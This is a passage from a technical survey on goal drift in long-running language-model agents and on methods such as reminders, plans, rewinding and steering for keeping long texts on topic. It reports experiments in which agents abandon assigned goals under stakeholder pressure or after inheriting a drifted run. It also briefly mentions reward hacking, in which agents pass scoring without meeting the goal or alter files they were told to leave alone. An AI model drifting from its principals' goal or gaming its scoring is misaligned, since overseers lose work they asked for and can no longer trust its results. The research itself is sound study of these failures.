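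An agent that drifts from its goal may also have sent emails or spent money, which it can't undo by deleting text. Scripts it wrote can affect later work too. *No Reset* (2026) gave agents sequences of tasks without clearing the context, so scripts from one task remained available in the next, along with their assumptions. Among runs where a script collected results page by page, 77% succeeded if the script stopped at a fixed limit and 87% if it checked that it had everything. The comparison is observational, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

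### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made an early measurement of goal drift in agents. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund:

1. The system prompt sets the goal, for example to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio.
2. Each step is one quarter. The agent receives new share prices and uses tools to research, buy and sell shares.
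3. The shares fall into two groups. One suits the assigned goal and the other a competing goal, such as profit.
4. News articles and emails from stakeholders push towards the competing goal, though never as a direct instruction. Once the agent gives in, further articles praise the new strategy.

In a second version, goal switching, the agent has instructions to pursue profit first, as a means to the real goal, until the fund reaches a certain value. The agent then has to detect that the fund has reached this value and return to cutting emissions.

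There are two scores, and both compare a test run with a baseline run that has neither pressure nor a temporary goal. For drift by action, let φ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into shares that suit its goal:

drift by action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

If the agent invests 80% of the money this way in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Drift by inaction applies only after a goal switch. Here ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong group:

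drift by inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

An agent that ends with 35% of its portfolio in high-emission companies, compared with 5% in the baseline, scores 0.3. Each setting had 20 pairs of runs. Negative differences count as zero before averaging, so random variation alone produces a slightly positive score, and very small scores mean little.

Under 30 quarters of pressure, drift by action reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Emails caused the most drift when they appealed to the model's helpfulness, for instance toward pension funds. Drift fell significantly for every model when the system prompt called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague prompt, since a real fund manager would also consider stakeholders'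 complaints.

Goal switching was harder, even with the stronger prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift by action in 240 runs and only slight drift by inaction, even after a temporary phase of 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Across models, drift by inaction was consistently larger than drift by action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

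### Distance or example

A longer temporary phase increased drift. This may have happened because the goal was too far back in the context or because the context contained too many examples of pursuing something else. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations.

To test whether distance causes drift, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than after the real phase in nearly every case, and it rose only slightly as the message got longer. This is fairly good evidence against distance as the main cause, but a repeated token is about the easiest text for a model to ignore, and real tool results might dilute the goal more.

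To test imitation, the researchers kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced everything the agent had done with a nonsense sentence. Drift scores rose with the number of these exchanges in the context. Models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to drift most here, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The drift score can also be high without a change of goal, because an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift even though it has not adopted the competing goal.

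The third test was the most informative for later work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued runs begun by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet showed drift by action for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's runs. Again, most of the individual differences were not significant.

Imitation would also explain why pressure alone had so little effect under a strong prompt. An agent that starts out faithful to its goal fills its context with faithful trades, and it can keep to the goal by repeating them. After a goal switch, the agent has to go against the pattern of its earlier trades.

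Much longer runs also provide little evidence that distance explains the failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes collapsed into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

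### Taking over a run that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the goal was profit and the prompt was very explicit, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and had each newer model take over for ten quarters. In another version, GPT-4o mini first pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 quarters, then continued for ten more quarters after it should have returned to profit. The new model took over a history in which the goal had already changed but the agent's behaviour had not properly adjusted.

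| Test | Newer models that consistently followed the goal |
|---|---|
| Pressure only, own history | All |
| Takeover after pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
| Takeover after a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

The prompt was just as explicit in the takeovers, so the main difference was the text already in the context. The takeovers are stronger evidence that earlier text can cause goal drift than the nonsense test is, because the models were continuing a realistic record and could still trade.

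Part of the measured drift, though, came from the portfolio rather than the text. Menon and colleagues scored each quarter as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (aligned − misaligned) / total

where the three quantities are the money in the right shares, the money in the wrong shares and the total budget. A fund with everything in the right shares scores 0, and one split equally between the two groups scores 0.5. A model that inherits the wrong shares can reach zero only by selling them. After the 32-quarter phase, the models that fell short usually recognised the correct goal and invested new money properly but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly covered existing holdings. It could also be a failure to clean up after someone else.

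Inherited holdings don't explain all of the drift, because after the pressure runs, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made trades that increased it further. In another test, each model began with its own faithful record of 15 quarters, and the researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal. The thinking version of Sonnet switched to the new one, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Reasoning before acting seems to help a model go against its own record, though it did not protect Sonnet from drift in the takeovers.

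How often a model obeyed the system prompt poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among those that drifted most in takeovers. Gemini usually obeyed the user but adapted well when the system prompt changed.

The effect was also weaker in a second setting, in which agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a pressured run, and only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini did after a goal switch. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task made recovery easier. An agent can correct the whole queue in one step, whereas a fund manager has to identify and sell each unsuitable holding.

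For the agent with the logbooks, this suggests that a new model brought in at step 400 might well continue indexing, even if it could correctly state that the goal was a guide. Arike and colleagues found that a model's stated goal closely matched its drift. But newer models can name the right goal and still miss it, so asking a model for its goal is now a weaker check.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

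*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, from October 2026, tested a simpler kind of persistence, keeping count. Qwen3-8B, without its thinking mode, processed up to 400 ledger records one at a time and had to number each answer. With no irrelevant text added, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text preceded every record, it lost count in all 20 runs, although its other work on each record showed no clear decline.

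The study then added 10 to the count in the model's own history at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

A further experiment combined the irrelevant text with different reminders over 200 steps. The first row comes from earlier runs on the same machine.

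| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error | Answers with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block, then the true count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block, then neutral text of equal length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block, with the true count given once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The single reminder had no visible effect in 5 of the 15 runs that needed it. In another 8, the count was right for at least five steps, but in 4 of those it later went wrong again.

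These results don't measure how well a model keeps a goal, because a goal stays the same and the model can look it up in the prompt, while a count has to be updated at every step. Keeping a count is more like tracking progress through a task, such as whether a temporary phase is over or whether enough logbooks are transcribed. An agent that has written "transcription in progress" 200 times may write it again for the same reason that Qwen3-8B kept the wrong number.

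The content of the reminder mattered a great deal. When the reminder repeated the task's rules before every record instead of giving the count, the model made errors in recognising duplicate records within 25 steps in every run, and counting errors in 6 of 8 runs on the main test machine. If this carries over to agents, "You have finished the logbooks on the lamp and should now write that chapter" would be a better reminder than the full instructions. But the count supplied in the study was known to be correct. A program that tracks an agent's progress could be wrong, and the agent would then probably follow the wrong state just as closely.

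### Agents of autumn 2026

The best recent evidence comes from agents that built 3D computer games from written specifications. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) ran 108 such tasks, averaging about 1,000 model calls per run. The software compacted the context several times during a run. A language model then reviewed sampled operations from each quarter of the run and judged whether they still served the task, a measure the paper calls goal retention.

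| Model | Goal retention, all tasks | Large tasks, first quarter | Large tasks, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 84.5% | 96.2% |

Kimi K3 did worst in the first quarter, although dilution or accumulated errors should have made the last quarter the worst. This was mostly because it broke rules about procedure, such as starting to code when it should only have been planning. Without those violations, its overall figure was 99.3%. Late in large tasks, 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations followed its original plan, and nearly all the others still served the goal. An evaluator who compared the work only with the original plan would have mistaken these departures for drift.

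These agents had no competing goal and were continuing their own mostly faithful work, so the result is closer to Menon's basic test than to the takeovers. No comparable takeover results exist for these newer models, so it is unclear whether they share the earlier models' weakness.

Judging operations one at a time can also miss the problem with the logbooks, where each step serves the task but the steps together do not. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging calls on type checks and isolated tests, none of which displayed the game. A reviewer would rightly say that each call served the task, yet in blind comparisons players preferred GPT-6 Astra's games by a wide margin. The two models' games did about equally well on functional tests. Passing tests may have partly displaced the aim of making a good game, or Kimi K3 may simply be worse at visual work, and high goal retention is compatible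 with either explanation.

### Time horizons as indirect evidence

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR expresses such abilities as time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time an agent spends working. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

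Success on a long task requires the agent to reach the goal, so an agent with a horizon of many hours can evidently often hold a goal through long pieces of work, or return to it in time. The success rate also limits how common ruinous drift can be. If drift caused every failure and were equally likely in each hour's worth of human work, a 50% success rate at 16 hours would imply a chance h per hour given by

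(1 − h)¹⁶ = 0.5

or about 4%. At a horizon of one hour, roughly where the best models stood in March 2025, the same calculation gives 50%. The true rates must be lower, because agents also fail through lack of skill.

Estimates of this limit are rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the figures for how long tasks take people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the rate of improvement.

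A success rate also doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. An agent that abandoned the goal and one that pursued it with a faulty program both count as failures. If the scoring program checks only the result, an agent can also pass after a long detour or after changing files it was told to leave alone. METR reviews runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, because such a run could pass without meeting the goal.

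METR's established tasks also make it relatively easy to keep a goal because they are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. An agent that runs tests as it works gets frequent evidence of whether it is on course. As of January 2026, none of the tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so they lacked a major source of drift that Kruthof found, a user's later requests. The fund simulation, by contrast, included many emails in favor of another goal.

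The November report added more open-ended tasks, with weaker results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. This could reflect poor judgement rather than drift, and the score alone can't show which. Finding out would require reading the failed runs to look for the first action that no longer served the original request.

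## Choosing and combining the methods

Limited access to the model rules out some methods, and limited compute rules out others. The table's example is the 13,000-token lighthouse guide, written either with a 100-token reminder after every 1,000 tokens or in ten sections from a plan. Monitoring and rewinding means repeatedly scoring the text during generation and rewriting any part that fails.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation per token written | Characteristic failure |
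|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Text | Reading 0.1 tokens | The model comments on the reminder, or follows one that is out of date |
| Plan with separate sections | Text | Reading about 0.85 tokens, plus updating the record | Later sections obey a mistake in the outline or record |
| Monitoring and rewinding | Text | Judging 1 token, plus rewriting what fails | The loop deletes a legitimate digression |
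| Best of four sections | Text | Writing 3 tokens and judging 4 | All four versions drift, or the judge prefers a bad one |
| Several drafts at once | Text or logits | Writing 1 token per extra draft, plus scoring | All the drafts soon share the same early chapters |
| Topic score for each word | Logits | Scoring up to 200 candidates | The score fades once the text looks on topic |
| Classifier-free guidance | Logits from two runs | One more forward pass | The effect fades when both runs predict the same text |
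| Attention boost | Weights | Almost none | The model writes about its instructions |
| Steering vector | Weights | Almost none | The topic appears where it makes no sense, then the text repeats itself |

"Almost none" covers only the running cost, since a boost or a vector needs tuning for each model first.

Methods combine best when they fail in different ways. Word-by-word topic scores and classifier-free guidance can both lose their effect late in a text, so combining them may not help much there. A plan and a rewinding loop complement each other better, because the loop's judge can catch a section that follows a bad outline if it sees the original request.

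### Prompting against steering

Most direct comparisons have favoured prompting over steering. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), two Gemma 2 models had to answer everyday requests while working in a concept that usually had nothing to do with them. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score was

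3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three was zero. An answer full of bridges that ignored the request would therefore score nothing.

Across 500 concepts in each setting, prompting averaged 0.89 and the best fine-tuning method averaged 0.74. A steering vector trained for the task scored 0.54, a difference of averages scored 0.24, and a sparse-autoencoder feature scored 0.17. Prompting's score also rose with model size, from about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter one, while the difference of averages stayed at 0.24.

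Later studies changed the task or the steering method. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied how specific the target was, from a broad intent such as enthusiasm to a particular word such as "hooray". *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five format rules and tool use over several turns, among other tasks. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tested a new steering method on AxBench.

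| Study and task | Prompting | Best steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, concepts, 0 to 2 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, same concepts, 0 to 2 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Xu and colleagues, broad intent, 0 to 4 | 2.96 | 3.02 |
| Xu and colleagues, exact wording, 0 to 4 | 3.12 | 1.92 |
| Cai and colleagues, format rules | 90–96% | 28–39% |
| Cai and colleagues, tools over several turns | 1.0–9.5% | 1.2–10.5% |

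The first four rows are for Gemma 2 9B, and the last two cover three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Steering did about as well as prompting on broad targets and much worse on exact ones. None of the steering methods Cai and colleagues tested ever got a model to end with a fixed sentence. "Lighthouses" is a broad target, so a steering vector might well keep the text on topic, but it would be a poor way to get a safety checklist at the end.

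Heyman and Vandeputte's method won on AxBench, but it can have more side effects than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods using eleven measures of side effects, including relevance, fluency, mathematics and safety. Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had more side effects overall. In one test on the smaller Gemma model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance to the request by 0.11, while Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48.

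Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that choosing sparse-autoencoder features with labelled data greatly improves their performance on AxBench, though prompting still does better. They also give the simplest reason prompting is so hard to beat, which is that the models were trained to follow instructions.

Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements suggest a second reason. They ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their method imitates the prompt by calculating a separate steering strength for each token from its activation. A prompt can also state a condition, such as "include a shipwreck only if it teaches something about maintenance", which is hard to express as a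 single direction.

These comparisons are weak evidence about how the methods perform 30 pages into a text. Wu and colleagues stopped each answer at 128 tokens, and Xu and colleagues report that they did not test long contexts. Prompting therefore did better at lengths where the prompt has lost little of its influence. Steering did slightly better in the multi-turn tool tests, but both methods failed about 90% of the time or more.

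Prompting and steering can also be combined. Adding one of Heyman and Vandeputte's steering methods to the prompt raised compliance with format instructions in all four models they tested, for example from 86% to 93% in Gemma 2 9B and from 62% to 86% in Mistral 7B. Coherence hardly changed in Gemma but fell from 82 to 76 out of 100 in Mistral.

### The missing comparison

No published test seems to compare all these families on one long text with a set topic. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* comes closest, with runs of 32 to 8,464 steps. It compares a system prompt alone, a new instruction at every step, steering with a preselected setting, and a program that tries several steering settings at each step and keeps the best match. But its target, the force of the wind, was meant to change, and none of the four methods used a plan, guidance or an attention boost.

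A fair test would give every method the same model and the same amount of computation, and would score how well the text keeps to its goal as well as its theme. The benchmark from He and colleagues could supply the task, since it already counts how many sections of a long text meet a set theme. Until someone runs such a test, any ranking of the methods for long texts has to rely on short tests and on how each method works.

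Two smaller comparisons would also be useful, one between rewinding and best-of-four at equal compute, and one between an attention boost and a plain reminder in texts of 10,000 tokens or more.

### Monitoring and rewinding

A program can catch drift while the model is still writing:

1. Let the model write one window, then score it against the request and the section's aim.
2. If the window passes, save this position and continue.
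3. If it fails, delete the text back to the last good window.
4. Restate the aim at the end of the context, change the random seed and generate again.
5. After two or three failed attempts at the same place, stop and ask a person.

The loop deletes off-topic text instead of correcting it, because a correction would leave that text in the context. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that corrections can slow drift but not reverse it, since the faulty text still influences what follows.

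Cutting back to the last paragraph that passes is safer than cutting at the window boundary, because drift can begin in a window that passes. In the worked example, the two-window rule dated the drift to window 6, but the ship had already run aground in window 5, which passed. Cutting at the boundary would leave the ship in the context.

*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) describes a similar loop for generating code, which checks each statement as the model writes it. After two failures in a row at the same place, it instead goes back to the statement where the model was least certain. It caps the total number of tokens at twice the program's maximum length. Such a cap matters even more for prose, which has no syntax checker to determine whether a passage is acceptable.

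False alarms are the main cost. Suppose the guide has 40 windows of 250 words, and the threshold is the 5th percentile of the human-written control. If the guide never drifts, the expected number of needless rewinds is

40 × 0.05 = 2

and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Two rewinds mean writing about 650 extra tokens, or 5% of the guide. (The rewritten windows can also trigger false alarms, which raises the average to 2.1.) Requiring two low windows in a row would cut needless rewinds to about 0.1 per guide if the windows are independent, but real drift would then continue for another window before the program reacted.

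A five per cent false-alarm rate adds little computation as long as the false alarms are random. The chapter on lens-making is a harder case because its subject causes the low score. Every new version would also be about glassmaking and fail, until the model happened to write something blander. This is the best argument for capping the number of attempts and for using a judge that is given the section's aim.

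A model can also learn to monitor its own output. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B that could write a reset marker and restart its answer. The paper's examples include one where the model correctly reset an unsafe answer, one where it needlessly reset a safe answer, and one where it failed to reset an unsafe answer.

Rewinding usually needs fewer tokens than best-of-four. If each attempt at a section has an 80% chance of staying on topic and the judge is perfect, rewriting only the failures takes an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts per section. Best-of-four always takes four attempts, but it can run them in parallel, and it picks the best version, whereas rewinding accepts the first that passes.

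### Stopping early and choosing between sentences

A program could also stop generating when the text starts to go wrong. Spataru and colleagues tried this in 2024 on short biographies written by LLaMa2-70B, where the problem was false statements rather than a change of topic. They also tried having the model write five versions of each sentence and keeping the best.

To score a sentence, they had the model write three more biographies of the same person and looked for similar sentences in them. A sentence with no close match was more likely to be invented. One stopping rule ended the text when agreement with the other biographies had fallen by a set amount since the first sentence. Another rule, which needed less computation, ended the text as soon as the end-of-text token was among the ten most probable next tokens.

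| Method | Facts per biography | Correct | Computation, baseline = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the length limit | 44 | 45% | 1 |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10 | 82% | 0.2 |
| Stop when the end token is in the top ten | 5 | 70% | 0.1 |
| Stop when agreement falls, strictest setting | 10 | 70% | 6 |
| Best of five for each sentence | 40 | 53% | 40 |
| Best of five, with the strictest stopping rule | 12 | 71% | 11 |

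The computation figures are rough because the paper rounds them to the leading digit. The method in the second row can't be used in practice, because finding the true drift point requires knowing which facts are correct. Even stopping at that point lost 58% of the correct facts along with the false ones, and the strictest agreement rule lost 65%.

Choosing between sentences kept nearly the full length but gained only 9 points, and it took about 40 times the computation. Most of that computation was spent comparing sentences, so a scorer that needs less of it would reduce the total a lot. Letting the model consult a question-answering system did not improve accuracy at full length, and the model sometimes began to write about the system instead of the person.

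Stopping when the text drifts works poorly for the lighthouse guide as a whole, because the guide would end at the first shipwreck and never reach the safety checklist. It works better within a section that has already covered what it needed to. Choosing sentences by their agreement with other drafts doesn't prevent drift if those drafts also turn to shipwrecks, because a sentence about a shipwreck will then agree with them closely.

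### An order for adding methods

It makes sense to start with the cheapest methods and keep each one only if it improves a measurement. The baseline is a clear prompt containing only the topic and goal statements. Wan and Chen paid about 2 cents for a DeepSeek-V4-Flash story of this length, so 20 baseline guides would cost about 40 cents before judging. If they drift no more often than the human control, no other method is needed.

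| Order | Method | Measurement that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reminder | Failures drop by more than they do with an unrelated message of the same length |
| 2 | Plan with separate sections | Late windows still fail more often than early ones, or guides leave out equipment, and the plan reduces this |
| 3 | Monitoring and rewinding | Some sections still fail, and the judge agrees with people on a few dozen windows |
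| 4 | Best of four | Versions that pass still differ clearly in quality, or rewinding takes too long |
| 5 | Attention boost | Moving the goal closer to the new text reduces drift, but not enough |
| 6 | Classifier-free guidance | Predictions with and without the request still differ where digressions begin |
| 7 | Steering vector | The goal score rises along with the topic score, and fluency holds |

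The list omits word-by-word topic scores and parallel drafts because a judge that sees the request and compares whole sections can do much the same job.

Twenty guides per version are enough to detect only large effects. A drop in the number of drifting guides from ten to two is convincing, but a drop from ten to seven could easily be chance. The judge that measures the result should also be different from the one inside the loop.

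### The lighthouse guide with text access only

Someone who needs a single guide from a chatbot can skip the experiments. They can ask for an outline of ten sections, check every line against the goal, and request one section at a time in a new conversation. Each request restates the goal, so no separate reminder is needed.

After each section, a second conversation judges it using the original request, the aim and two or three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new keeper could now drain the air tank. If the section fails, it is simplest to go back to its start and generate it again, because chatbots often can't continue from the middle of an edited page. The failed version should not go into the record.

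With the made-up 80% pass rate, this takes about 16,000 written tokens, compared with 52,000 for best-of-four. If a section fails three times, its aim probably needs rewriting. The judge should also check the whole guide at the end.

### The lighthouse guide with open weights

The plan is still useful with access to the weights. It keeps the context at about 2,400 tokens, so an attention boost has much less dilution to offset. Starting each section with a fresh context also clears the KV cache, so steered states can't build up from one section to the next. A steering vector then has to work for only about 1,300 tokens at a time instead of 13,000, which is still longer than most of the steering tests but much closer to their length.

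Rewinding becomes more precise and needs less computation, because the program can cut the text and the cache at the last good paragraph and continue from there without reading the earlier text again. At every token, it can also monitor three signals that Marwah and colleagues propose: attention to the prompt, the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the end of the prompt, and entropy. All three can change for harmless reasons, so it is better to use them to decide when to call the judge than to trigger a rewind directly.

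A system can reserve stronger interventions for when it detects a failure. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes this approach for speech synthesis. When the system skips part of its script, it goes back to where the failure began, changes the random seed and restricts attention to keep speech and script aligned. It lifts the restriction once the speech has passed the point where it detected the failure.

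For the guide, the equivalent would be to rewind to the paragraph before the shipwreck and boost attention to the goal sentence for about the next 300 tokens. Generating the rest of the section without a boost should make the model less likely to write about the instruction. If the text keeps returning to the ship, a weak maintenance vector could replace the boost over the same stretch. Nobody seems to have tested this for keeping text on topic, so it should first be shown to work better than an ordinary rewind with a restated aim on the same failed sections.
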